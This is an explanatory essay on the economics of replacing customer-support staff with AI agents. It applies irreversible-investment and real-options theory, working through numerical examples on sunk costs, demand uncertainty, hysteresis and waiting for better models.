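# How sunk costs and uncertain demand affect the pace at which AI agents replace workers

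## What it takes to replace a worker with an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step work by itself. A firm replaces workers with agents when it gives an agent work that paid staff did, or that it would otherwise have hired people to do. Economists and forecasters disagree about how fast this will happen, and much of the disagreement is about how long firms will take to hand over a job once an agent can do it, which may be years. One possible explanation for the delay is the cost of installing an agent and how much of that cost a firm could get back if the project failed. This explanation comes from the theory of irreversible investment, which economists developed for decisions such as opening a mine.

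Customer support is a convenient case to study because software companies publish prices for AI support agents and the work is easy to count. For example, a firm might have twenty support staff who answer 10,000 customer conversations a month about lost parcels, refunds, forgotten passwords and occasional angry complaints.

### Four dates for one job

Four dates matter for the job these twenty people do, and they are easy to confuse. The feasibility date is when an agent can handle a conversation to the required standard, whatever that costs. The cost date is when it can do so for less than the wage of the person who would have answered. The installation date is when the firm connects an agent to its systems and starts sending it conversations. The employment date is when the number of people working in support falls.

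Lee (2026), in *Position*, a paper that urges machine learning researchers to take up labour forecasting, similarly distinguishes what AI can do, what people use it for, how firms redesign work around it and what happens to employment. "Capability does not imply adoption," Lee writes, and these outcomes change at different speeds. Time savings on a single task can appear quickly, while redesigning an organisation and retraining its workers take much longer. The dates also affect one another. For example, a shortage of support staff raises their wages, which brings the cost date forward and gives firms a reason to install agents.

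The cost date depends on the wage of the workers the firm would replace. Intercom's *AI Customer Service Agent Pricing Comparison*, a 2026 guide from the company that sells a support agent called Fin, puts a conversation with a human at $6 to $8 and charges $0.99 for each one that Fin resolves. On those figures the cost date has passed. For a firm with low-paid offshore staff, the saving is smaller and could disappear. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that by 2030 AI will cost more than $3 per resolved conversation, above the cost of many offshore workers, as vendors stop subsidising their prices and firms give agents harder cases that use more computing. Even so, $3 is half of Intercom's lowest figure for a human conversation. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a research group's index of its own studies, reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about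 47% a quarter since 2023. Gartner and Epoch AI could both be right, because Epoch AI tracked the price of a fixed level of performance on tests in maths, science and games, whereas Gartner expects buyers to keep moving to harder work.

The employment date is also hard to identify, because a firm can replace workers by not hiring them. Intercom reports that Nuuly, a clothing rental service, resolves 49% of its conversations instantly and has achieved 40% "headcount avoidance", meaning hires it did not have to make. That counts as replacement, though it would not appear in layoff statistics. Replacement can also be reversed. Gartner expects new rules on the right to talk to a human to raise the volume of staffed conversations by 30% by 2028, and thinks that firms may have to rehire.

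### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents improve fastest on work with a checkable result. OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish research tasks from its own staff. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

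Whole pieces of professional work remain harder. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Benchmark results can make a job look closer to feasible than it is. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert hours, that the model can complete with a given reliability, often 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate every job. The human experts used for comparison lack context, so they are more like freelancers in their first week than experienced colleagues. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no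 program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal results with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores, and finds that the benchmark horizons are 33 times longer at 80% reliability. The ratio is rough because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability, and OpenAI's staff may give the models some tasks that nobody could finish.

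Support work divides the same way. A refund request is short and well specified, and anyone can check whether the money went back. A furious complaint has none of these qualities. Intercom says that Fin resolves an average of 76% of conversations across more than 8,000 customers, and that this rate rises by about 1% a month. It also cites outside analyses that put a rival, Gorgias, at 26% to 56%, below the 60% that Gorgias advertises. Sellers supplied these figures, which depend on what counts as resolved. Zendesk, another vendor, bills only when a second AI model confirms within 72 hours that the customer's problem is solved, so a customer who stops writing does not count. A firm that counts silence as a resolution will judge replacement feasible earlier than a firm that requires confirmation.

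An AI agent that could do all of a worker's current tasks might still not be able to replace the worker, because the job can change. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that models matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, while the economic effect stayed small. It attributes this partly to people moving to work that AI cannot yet do. If AI writes better podcast questions than the host, for example, the host's value shifts to asking good follow-ups during the recording. Similarly, support staff who no longer reset passwords may spend their time on disputes.

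### What the firm pays and what it saves

Intercom calculates the bill for a team of this size, with an agent resolving 60% of the 10,000 monthly conversations. The table compares the prices of two agents, Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce, with a human cost of $7 a conversation, the middle of Intercom's range. The Agentforce column uses its original price of $2 for every conversation, resolved or not.

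| For a team of twenty | Fin | Agentforce |
|---|---|---|
| Paid once | No set-up fee | $50,000–$150,000 for implementation |
| Paid yearly, whatever the volume | Nothing required | $42,000 for software seats |
| Paid yearly, by use | $71,280 | $240,000 |
| Yearly staff cost of the 72,000 resolved conversations | $504,000 | $504,000 |
| Yearly saving | about $433,000 | $222,000 |

Intercom adds that Agentforce customers typically pay consultants a further $10,000 to $25,000 a month. The low end of that range cuts the yearly saving to $102,000, and the high end turns it into a loss. But Intercom is describing a competitor's product, partly from third-party estimates, and Salesforce now recommends newer per-action pricing that Intercom estimates costs about a fifth as much. The table is therefore more reliable on the kinds of cost involved than on their amounts.

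The firm saves the $504,000 only if it employs about twelve fewer people or avoids hiring that many as it grows. If all twenty workers stay, customers wait less, but the firm pays for the agent on top of its existing payroll. Intercom's own scenarios still include the cost of twenty software seats after the agent is deployed. Twelve fewer people is probably too high an estimate, because the remaining conversations are harder and take longer.

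A fixed cost does not change with the amount of work done. A sunk cost is one the firm cannot recover once it has paid, even if it drops the project. The software seats are a fixed cost, since the firm pays the same for them in quiet and busy months, but they are barely sunk, because it can cancel them when the contract ends. The implementation fee is both fixed and sunk. Much of it is integration cost, the cost of connecting an agent to a firm's data, software, checks and working routines. For the support team, that means letting the agent look up orders, issue refunds up to some limit, pass a customer to a person, and leave a record that a supervisor can inspect. Nobody else would buy the result, because it fits only one firm.

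Fin's charge is an example of usage pricing, in which a buyer pays for the amount of AI used and owes nothing when it is idle. Integration still costs money even with no set-up fee, because staff have to write down the refund policy and test the agent's answers. A support manager at Anthropic, a Fin customer, told Intercom that the agent had to become part of how the team worked.

### Discounting and the break-even point

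A firm pays for installation at the start and collects the savings over years, so it needs a way to compare money at different dates. Discounting does this by shrinking later sums at a yearly rate, which stands for what the money could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar that arrives in a year is worth 91 cents today, and a dollar in two years 83 cents. For a saving *S* that arrives every year without end, at a discount rate *r*, the terms add up to something simple:

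*S*/(1 + *r*) + *S*/(1 + *r*)² + *S*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *S*/*r*

A project breaks even when its expected discounted gains equal its cost. If installation costs *I*, the break-even yearly saving is *r* × *I*.

Suppose the support team's customer records are in systems so old that connecting an agent to them costs $2 million, far more than the published fees. The firm would then break even by saving 10% × $2 million = $200,000 a year. At Fin's prices the team would save about $433,000 a year, so by this test the firm should go ahead.

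If the firm has to rebuild the installation after five years, the break-even point rises to about $528,000 a year and the same project loses money. The firm may have to do so even sooner. Zendesk declared an older tier of its support agents obsolete in May 2026 and set the end of that December as its last day.

The saving is also uncertain because it depends on how many customers write in. In Stripe's interview *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's O'Reilly says buyers do not always know their future conversation volume, which can change with the season, or what share of it a new agent will resolve. If the team's volume halved, the saving would fall to about $216,000, barely enough to break even, even if the installation lasted forever.

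### Sunk costs before and after payment

Before the firm signs, it can still keep the $2 million, so it should install the agent only if it expects the savings to be worth more. After it has paid, it can't get the money back, so only future running costs and savings should affect its decisions.

Suppose the firm installs the agent and conversations then drop by three quarters, shrinking the saving to about $108,000 a year. Managers would not have installed the agent if they had foreseen this, but they should keep it running, because switching it off would recover none of the $2 million and would lose the $108,000 a year. If someone would buy the installation for $1.5 million, the firm should sell, because at 10% that sum is worth $150,000 a year. With no buyer, a firm that already has the agent keeps it at any saving between zero and $200,000 a year, while an identical firm without one does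 not install it.

A manager commits the "sunk cost fallacy" if they keep an agent that costs more to run than the staff it replaced just because the firm has already spent $2 million on it. Hesitating before spending the money is not a fallacy, because the firm can still save it.

There are three competing views on why there is a gap between the cost date and the installation date, and on how long a firm should wait. The irreversible-investment account holds that installation costs are sunk and the volume of work is uncertain, so a firm does best to wait for a saving well above the break-even point. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called the option value of waiting. A second view is that agents sold under usage pricing have such low sunk costs that firms have little reason to wait, so replacement should follow soon after the cost date. A third view attributes the delay to scale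 and reorganisation. On this view, small firms have too little work to cover the fixed costs, and firms of any size must redesign jobs and routines around an agent before it saves them much, which would take years even if everyone knew next year's volume of work.

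## Why sunk costs and uncertain demand make waiting pay

A firm can't recover the money it spends installing an AI agent, but if it waits, it can still install one later. McDonald and Siegel illustrate this asymmetry in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (a 1982 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) with a plan to build a canal through the Everglades, the Florida wetland. The canal would damage the wetland permanently, whereas a government that postpones building can still change its mind. They conclude that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, and they derive a formula for that margin. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* applies the same reasoning to new equipment, new products and additions to the workforce.

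### Installing this year or next

For the support team with old record systems, connecting an agent would cost $2 million, none of which the firm could recover. Suppose that the team's volume depends on one large retailer, which will decide next year whether to expand its contract or cut it back, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. The agent would save the firm $200,000 this year. From next year on, it would save $300,000 a year forever if the retailer expands its contract and $100,000 a year forever if the retailer cuts it back. The discount rate is 10%.

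This year's saving arrives at once, and the expected saving in every later year is also $200,000, the average of the two outcomes. The expected savings are therefore worth

$200,000 + $200,000/0.10 = $2.2 million.

After paying $2 million the firm is $0.2 million ahead, so the project passes the break-even test.

If the firm waits a year, it gives up the first $200,000 but learns what the retailer has decided. If the retailer expands, the savings from then on are worth $0.3 million + $3 million = $3.3 million, and the firm installs and gains $1.3 million. If the retailer cuts back, the savings are worth only $1.1 million, so the firm keeps its $2 million and gains nothing. The plan to wait is worth half of $1.3 million, discounted by one year:

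½ × $1.3 million/1.10 = $0.59 million.

Waiting is worth $0.39 million more than installing now. The break-even test doesn't show this because it compares installing now with never installing. As McDonald and Siegel point out, installing today and installing tomorrow are two projects, and the firm can choose only one, so it should choose the more valuable.

The $0.39 million gain from waiting comes from the chance to avoid a bad investment. Waiting costs the firm $200,000 in savings, but delaying the $2 million payment by a year is worth $182,000, so the net cost is $18,000. Waiting also gives the firm a one-in-two chance of avoiding a payment of $2 million for savings worth $1.1 million. That $0.9 million loss is $0.82 million in today's money, and half of it is $0.41 million. Subtracting the $18,000 leaves $0.39 million.

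Waiting gains less if the cost is not fully sunk. If the firm could sell the installation next year for $1.5 million, installing too early would lose it $0.5 million instead of $0.9 million, and the advantage of waiting would shrink to $0.21 million. If the firm could recover all but $40,000 of the cost, waiting would gain it nothing. Waiting also gains nothing if the retailer's decision stays secret, because the firm would face the same choice a year later and be $18,000 worse off.

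### Why only bad news matters

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned this comparison into a general rule. A firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected mistake, which is the chance that the next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, the cost of delay is $18,000 and the expected mistake is $410,000, so the firm should wait.

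The $300,000 a year that the agent would save if the retailer expanded does not affect this calculation. If that saving were $500,000, installing now would be worth $1.2 million and waiting $1.59 million, so waiting would still be better by $0.39 million. But the result depends heavily on how much the agent would save if the retailer cut back. If it would still save $180,000 a year, the expected loss from installing too early would be only $9,000, less than the cost of delay, and the firm should install at once.

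Economists call this the bad news principle. Good news doesn't affect when the firm should invest, because the firm collects the higher savings whether it installed early or waited for the news. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, confirms the principle in a model where profits move up or down a step every period indefinitely. Changing the profits above the level at which the firm should invest does not change that level. A tax on very high profits, for example, would make the project less valuable without giving the firm any reason to start later.

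A project's value is therefore a poor guide to its urgency. With savings of $500,000 or $100,000, installing the agent now is worth $1.2 million, but the firm should wait. With savings of $300,000 or $180,000, installing it now is worth only $0.6 million, but the firm should go ahead. Managers deciding whether to hurry would learn more by estimating the savings in a bad year than in a good one.

Bernanke proves that waiting can pay for investors who enjoy risk as well as for those who dislike it, because waiting gives them information. He illustrates the value of information with an investor who estimates the odds of success from the share of white marbles in an urn and adds a white or black marble after each new observation. When the urn holds few marbles, each new one changes the estimate a lot, and the investor commits less money. A firm with three months of customer data is like an investor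 with few marbles, so each new observation changes its estimates more than it would for a firm with ten years of data.

When many firms face the same uncertainty, they may all wait and then invest at about the same time. In Bernanke's example, an economy imports energy from exporters who have formed a cartel that may not last. Firms put off buying both energy-using and energy-saving equipment until they know which they will need, and investment can collapse even though both kinds look worth buying. Gartner expects rules on a right to talk to a human, and customer support firms might similarly put off replacing workers until they see those rules. Replacement would then appear to stall before coming in a burst.

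### How far above break-even the saving must be

The example shows that waiting can be right, but not how large a saving would justify installing. To find that threshold, economists use a model in which the saving changes continuously and the firm can install at any moment. McDonald and Siegel let the value of the whole project fluctuate. The version below, in the style of Dixit and Pindyck, starts from the yearly saving *S* instead and gives the same formula.

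The saving follows geometric Brownian motion, a random path on which each percentage change is independent of the ones before:

*dS* = *μS dt* + *σS dz*

Over a short time *dt*, the saving grows at an average yearly rate *μ*, called the drift, and also receives a random shock *dz*, which averages zero. The volatility *σ* sets the size of the shocks. For comparison, McDonald and Siegel give 20% as the yearly volatility of the stock market.

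Once the firm has installed the agent, it expects savings worth *S*/(*r* − *μ*), provided that they grow more slowly than the discount rate *r*. Before it installs, it has only the right to install, whose value is some function *F*(*S*). That right pays nothing while the firm holds it, so its value must be expected to grow at the rate *r*. Itô's lemma, a rule for how a function of a randomly moving quantity changes, turns this requirement into an equation:

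½*σ*²*S*²*F*″ + *μSF*′ − *rF* = 0

The solution has the form *F* = *AS*^*β*, where *A* is a constant and *β* solves ½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *μβ* − *r* = 0. This quadratic has one root above 1 and one below zero. The negative root would make the right to install worth more as the saving shrank towards zero, so *β* is the root above 1.

Two conditions then fix the adoption threshold *S*\*, the saving at which the firm should stop waiting. The value-matching condition is that, at the threshold, the right to install is worth exactly what the firm gets by installing:

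*A*(*S*\*)^*β* = *S*\*/(*r* − *μ*) − *I*

The smooth-pasting condition is that the two sides also have the same slope there:

*βA*(*S*\*)^(*β* − 1) = 1/(*r* − *μ*)

The slopes must match at the threshold. If the project's value rose more steeply there than the value of the right, the firm would do better to wait a moment longer, because it would gain more from a small rise in the saving than it would lose from a small fall. If the value of the right rose more steeply, the project would be worth more than the right just below the threshold, so the firm should already have installed.

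Multiplying the smooth-pasting condition by *S*\*/*β* and substituting it into the value-matching condition removes *A* and leaves

*S*\* = *β*/(*β* − 1) × (*r* − *μ*)*I*.

The term (*r* − *μ*)*I* is the break-even saving, which equals the earlier *r* × *I* when there is no drift. The fraction *β*/(*β* − 1) is the hurdle ratio, which always exceeds 1. The firm should wait until the saving reaches the break-even saving multiplied by this ratio.

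With no drift and a 10% discount rate, the $2 million installation breaks even at a saving of $200,000 a year. The last column of the table shows what the right to install is worth at that saving, which is the value a firm gives up by installing then.

| Volatility | *β* | Hurdle ratio | Adoption threshold | Right to install, at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.00 | 1.25 | $250,000 | $0.16 million |
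| 20% | 2.79 | 1.56 | $312,000 | $0.32 million |
| 40% | 1.72 | 2.38 | $476,000 | $0.62 million |

The support team would save about $433,000 a year at Fin's prices, so it should install if volatility is 10% or 20% and wait if it is 40%. With no drift, the hurdle ratio depends only on the ratio of *σ*² to the discount rate, and McDonald and Siegel note that the hurdle ratio is exactly 2 when *σ*² equals the discount rate. At a 10% discount rate, the two are equal when volatility is about 32%.

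McDonald and Siegel reach their formula by a different route, which makes the trade-off between a larger gain and a longer wait easier to see. They suppose that the firm picks a threshold in advance, and they calculate what that plan is worth today. Its value is the gain from installing at the threshold, discounted for how long the saving may take to get there and the chance that it never does. Suppose the saving is now $200,000 and volatility is 20%. A plan to install at $250,000 is worth $0.27 million, since the firm will probably act soon but gain little. A plan to hold out for $400,000 is worth $0.29 million, since the gain is large but may be far off. The best plan is to install at $312,000, which is worth $0.32 million. Missing the best threshold by a moderate amount therefore loses the firm much less than installing at break-even, where the gain is zero.

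Growth in the saving raises the hurdle ratio but lowers the threshold in dollars. If the saving grows by 3% a year on average and volatility is 20%, the break-even saving falls to $140,000, the hurdle ratio rises to 2 and the threshold is $280,000. Growth alone accounts for part of the gap between $140,000 and $280,000. Even if the firm knew that the saving would grow by exactly 3% a year, it should wait until the saving reached $200,000, because until then the interest on the $2 million would exceed the saving.

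Halving the discount rate to 5% also has two effects at a volatility of 20%. It raises the hurdle ratio from 1.56 to 1.86, because a patient firm loses less by waiting, but it also halves the break-even saving, so the threshold falls from $312,000 to $186,000. Forecasters therefore need both the hurdle ratio and the discount rate to work out the threshold. To predict when savings will reach it, they also need to assume how fast savings grow.

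These figures assume that investors do not mind risk. McDonald and Siegel find that if investors dislike risk, more volatility can reduce the value of the right to install. When a project's value rises and falls with the stock market, investors demand a higher return for holding it as volatility increases, and this can outweigh the benefit of waiting for news.

### Why a firm may not rehire

In the model above, the saving can shrink but never turns negative, so a firm with an agent never has a reason to remove it. Real agents have running costs, such as software seats and the people who maintain the connection to the firm's systems. If volume collapses, staff may become the cheaper choice again. Dixit's 1989 model includes both a decision to start and a decision to stop, each with its own threshold.

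Suppose the agent costs $200,000 a year to run, whatever the volume of work, on top of the $2 million for installation. Going back to people would cost $200,000 in recruitment and training, and an abandoned installation would decay, so starting again would cost another $2 million. Only the wage bill for the work the agent would take over is uncertain, and it has a volatility of 20% and no drift.

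A manager who expected today's wage bill to last forever would install the agent once the bill passed $400,000, which covers the running cost and the interest on $2 million, and would rehire once it fell below $180,000, the running cost minus the interest on the cost of rehiring. Under uncertainty, solving the value-matching and smooth-pasting conditions at both thresholds with these numbers gives about $615,000 for installing and about $119,000 for rehiring.

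At any wage bill between those two figures, the firm keeps doing whatever it did before. The wage bill for the support team's resolved conversations, $504,000, lies in this range. Suppose a boom raises it to $620,000 for a year before it falls back to $504,000. The firm replaces the staff during the boom and doesn't rehire them afterwards, although volume is back where it started. A neighbouring firm whose wage bill peaked at $600,000 still has its staff. Economists use the term hysteresis for an effect that outlasts its cause.

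Just above the lower threshold, the firm keeps an agent that costs about $81,000 a year more than the staff would. It does so because volume may recover, and if it had dropped the agent, it would then have to pay $2 million again. The firm is trying to avoid a future expense, not justify a past one, so this is not the sunk cost fallacy.

Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, argues that businesses in general wait until prices are well above average cost before they invest, and put up with operating losses for long periods before they leave a market. This hysteresis can slow replacement, because firms keep their staff past the point where an agent would be cheaper, and it can make replacement hard to reverse. A forecast based only on current wages and AI prices would miss both effects.

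### Choosing between people, agents and a mixture

Most firms can also share the work between people and AI. *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty* (Liu, 2024) builds an option model in which a firm can use people only, use AI only, divide the tasks between them, or have AI do everything while people improve its output, which Liu calls "human in the loop". Demand follows geometric Brownian motion. For each unit of demand, the firm earns a profit of 10 from people's work, and from AI's work it earns 10 if the AI performs well and 5 if it performs badly. The firm pays 11 up front to work with people only and 3 to work with AI only.

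Liu finds that higher volatility raises the threshold at which a firm adopts any way of working and lowers the threshold at which it gives one up, so firms stay as they are over a wider range of conditions. When AI is more likely to perform well, firms adopt it sooner and, if they divide the work, give it a larger share of the tasks. At 20% volatility, that share is 48% if AI is sure to perform badly and 84% if it is equally likely to perform well or badly.

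Volatility reduces that share. With even odds, Liu's formulas and parameter values give a share of about 89% when volatility is 10%, 84% at 20% and 65% at 40%. This happens because a firm that faces more volatility waits for higher demand before it starts, and at higher demand the extra profit that people earn on each unit covers more of their extra cost.

This does not show that uncertain demand protects jobs. Liu treats the cost of people as a single unrecoverable upfront payment, whereas a real employer pays wages monthly and can reduce them, at some cost, when there is less work. People are therefore the larger sunk investment in Liu's model, which is the opposite of the support team's position. Raising volatility from 10% to 20% lifts both the threshold for using only people and the threshold for using only AI by 42%, so it favours neither.

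Liu also concludes that keeping a human in the loop is the best of the four, largely because of the review cost that the paper assumes. At the chosen values, it is profitable for the firm to have people raise the profit from AI's work by 228%, to about 25 per unit of demand, or two and a half times the profit from people working alone. Few support managers would expect checking an agent's refunds to add that much. The findings on volatility and waiting are more robust, because they come from the same *β*/(*β* − 1) that appears in McDonald and Siegel's formula.

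### Conditions for the argument to hold

Waiting pays only if the firm is able to delay. McDonald and Siegel assume that the right to install never expires, and a right that does expire is worth less. On the last day before it expires, the firm should install at any saving above break-even. A support team whose old software loses its vendor's backing next spring has to choose a replacement by then, so it has little to gain from waiting to see how the market changes.

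The option argument requires the cost to be sunk. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), which applies the argument to companies' AI systems, counts integration, data migration, controls, training and the redesign of work processes as sunk. The hurdle ratio does not depend on the size of these costs, but the dollar threshold does. If the support team could connect its agent for $20,000, it should still wait, at a volatility of 20%, until the saving reached 1.56 times break-even, which is only $3,120 a year. With a saving of $433,000 a year, it would pass that threshold on the first day. The option argument can therefore explain a long delay only where installation is expensive compared with the saving.

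For waiting to make sense, the firm must also learn something while it waits. As Bernanke notes, a firm has no reason to hold back if its uncertainty will not shrink soon. A firm learns about customer volume just by staying in business, but it may need to try an agent to learn how many conversations the agent can resolve. Tewari therefore treats a small trial as a third option besides installing and waiting. Tewari adds that AI models improve in the meantime, which is another reason to delay full installation.

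The swings in demand also have to last. In geometric Brownian motion, shocks are permanent, so if volume falls by a fifth today, the firm expects it to be a fifth lower in every later year. A firm that estimated volatility from its monthly figures would include temporary swings, such as a December rush of parcels that fades by February, and would set its threshold too high.

The basic model leaves out rivals. McDonald and Siegel allow for the chance that the project suddenly becomes worthless, for instance because a competitor brings out something better, and show that this works like a higher discount rate. With a 10% chance of this each year and a volatility of 20%, the project's value has to reach only 1.37 times its cost before the firm invests, instead of 1.56 times. But competition does not always make a firm invest sooner. Maoz explains economist John Leahy's earlier finding that a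 firm among many small, identical competitors should invest at the same threshold as a firm with no competitors. New entrants hold down profits only in good times, and by the bad news principle good times do not affect the decision to wait. A single rival that could take the customers permanently would be a stronger reason to invest sooner.

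## Waiting for better and cheaper models

Even a firm that knows exactly how many customer queries it will get next year may have a reason to wait, because next year's AI agent will probably be better than this year's. Nathan Rosenberg made this point about technology in general in *On technological expectations* (1976), arguing that firms that seem irrationally slow to adopt a machine may simply expect a better one. Paul David argued in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that government policies that speed up innovation can therefore slow adoption, because buyers expect the first version to become obsolete sooner.

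### Buying this version or the next

For the support team with old record systems, installation costs $2 million, and today's agent resolves 60% of conversations and saves about $433,000 a year. Suppose everyone knows that next year's agent will resolve two-thirds of them and save $480,000, and that a firm that installs today's agent is stuck with it. If this year's saving again arrives at once, installing now is worth

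$0.433 million + $4.33 million − $2 million = $2.76 million.

Waiting for next year's agent is worth

($0.48 million + $4.8 million − $2 million)/1.10 = $2.98 million.

The firm should wait, even though today's agent saves more than twice the break-even amount and nothing is uncertain. If it could move to the new agent for free, installing now would be worth $3.23 million and would be the better choice. The decision depends on upgrade capture, the share of later model improvement that an installed system gains without a new installation cost. In this example, installing now and waiting are equally good when upgrade capture is about 47%.

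Next year the firm may face the same choice again, with a still better agent on the way. Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, found that the firm should buy the best available version once its own technology has fallen far enough behind. The firm also revises its expectations as time passes without an advance, so a version it once rejected can become worth buying. A pause in AI progress could therefore lead to a burst of installations.

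Balcer and Lippman also claimed that faster progress always makes firms willing to fall further behind before they buy. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof and a numerical counterexample to the claim. Even where the claim holds, firms may not wait longer, because faster progress also makes them fall behind more quickly.

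Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument. Expected improvement may also explain a delay in steelmaking. According to Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, engineers developed the basic oxygen furnace in 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. Hoppe cites the economist Ulrich Doraszelski's argument that steel firms may have been waiting for the furnace to mature.

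These results depend on whether a buyer can upgrade later. *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality* (Smith and Ulu, 2012) compares a buyer that can buy only once with one that can buy again. The buyer that can buy again should take any version that pays for itself within the current period, because the purchase leaves it no worse off later. The buyer that can buy only once may wait even then, to save its purchase for something better.

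The chance to upgrade can also delay purchases. In one of their examples, a buyer's current technology yields 1 per period. A version yielding 2.8 costs 3 today, a version yielding 2 will be free next period, and one yielding 3 will be free the period after. A buyer who can adopt only once pays for the 2.8 version today, while one who can adopt repeatedly waits and takes both free versions.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

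Tewari puts numbers on this reasoning with a model in which a firm can install an AI system now, run a small trial or wait. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and enterprise software, and discloses that the paper's themes could affect Omega's investments. Such an investor has an interest in firms running trials instead of doing nothing. The algebra is easy to check, but the numbers are illustrative, and Tewari chose them so that each option is best in some case.

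The model has two dates. The AI frontier represents how good and cheap the best models are. It is 1 today and an uncertain *M* at the second date. At each date, a firm with a working system earns its capability times the frontier level its system reaches. Capability, which includes usable data and staff who can check an agent's work, starts at 0.8. Installation costs 2, and a unit earned at the second date is worth 0.95 today.

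A firm that deploys pays 2 and earns 0.8 at once. Running the system raises its capability to 1. Its system gains only a share *ρ* of the frontier's later progress, which is the upgrade capture. With E[*M*] for the expected frontier, deploying is worth

0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × [1 + *ρ*(E[*M*] − 1)].

A firm that waits pays nothing now, sees *M*, and installs only if that is profitable:

0.95 × E[max(0.8*M* − 2, 0)].

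A firm that runs a pilot pays 0.12 for a trial that earns nothing but raises its capability to 1.2. It then makes the same choice as the firm that waited:

0.95 × E[max(1.2*M* − 2, 0)] − 0.12.

With an expected frontier of 1.8 and *ρ* = 0.2, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying −0.098. Raising *ρ* to 0.8 lifts the value of deploying to 0.358 and leaves the others unchanged, so the firm should deploy at once. The pilot is worth more than waiting because what the firm learns lowers the frontier needed for installation to pay from 2.5 to 1.67. In Tewari's distribution, this raises the chance that installation pays from 5% to 57%. If the firm learned nothing it could use later, the pilot would lose 0.12.

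More uncertainty about the frontier makes waiting and piloting more valuable. If the frontier is certain to be 1.8, the pilot is worth 0.032 and waiting is worth nothing. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 2.6, the average is still 1.8, but the pilot is worth 0.412 and waiting is worth 0.038. These values rise because the firm can decline to install if the frontier is 1, losing nothing further, and gains much more than before if it is 2.6. A firm that has already deployed earns less in the bad case and more in the good one by equal amounts, so its expected value stays the same.

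Faster expected progress raises the value of all three choices, and the question is which rises most. Waiting and piloting gain only in the cases where the firm later installs, while deploying gains only the share *ρ*. A small, uniform improvement in the future frontier therefore favours the pilot over deploying when

(capability after a pilot) × (chance of installing later) > *ρ* × (capability after deploying).

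At an expected frontier of 1.8, the left side is 1.2 × 0.57 = 0.69 and the right side is *ρ*, so the pilot gains more whenever *ρ* is below 0.69. For plain waiting, the left side is 0.8 × 0.05, so waiting gains more than deploying only if *ρ* is below 0.04. With these numbers, faster progress gives firms a reason to experiment but little reason to wait.

The totals determine whether the firm changes its decision. The table uses Tewari's formulas and parameter values. Its last column gives the upgrade capture at which deploying does as well as the better of the other two choices.

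| Expected frontier | Wait | Pilot | Deploy, *ρ* = 0.2 | Deploy, *ρ* = 0.8 | *ρ* needed to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.000 | −0.103 | −0.174 | 0.054 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.117 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.160 | 0.726 | 0.016 | 0.814 | 0.73 |

A firm with an upgrade capture of 0.6 should wait if it expects a frontier of 1.4, deploy if it expects 1.8, and run a pilot if it expects 2.4. Faster expected progress makes early deployment easier to justify up to a point, then harder.

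Two simplifications affect these results. First, a firm that installs late has only one period to recover the whole cost, which is why waiting is worth so little. Second, a firm that has deployed can never pay again to catch up with the frontier. If it could, uncertainty would make deploying more valuable too, as in Smith and Ulu's repeat-purchase model. With *ρ* = 0.2, paying 2 again would be worthwhile only if the frontier passed 3.5, which almost never happens when the expected frontier is 1.8. Over many years of progress, however, the option to upgrade would matter.

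### What it costs to change the model

Upgrade capture is high if a firm can put a newer model into an installed system cheaply. Providers regularly force firms to change models by switching off old ones. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Software that only sends prompts needed a median of 6 new lines of code in 2 files. Software with agents or tools needed 63 lines in 5 files. Where developers had fine-tuned the old model (trained it further on their own examples), the change took 693 lines in 14 files, because that training does not carry over.

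In the smaller set of changes that people checked by hand, the medians for agents and other complex systems ranged from 224 to 411 lines. Even that is little work compared with a $2 million installation. But line counts leave out the time spent on testing, and public projects may differ from company systems. Public projects may also do too little testing, since only 4.5% of the changes mentioned an evaluation or test suite. Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the old model had shut down, so developers don't always upgrade promptly even when it takes little work.

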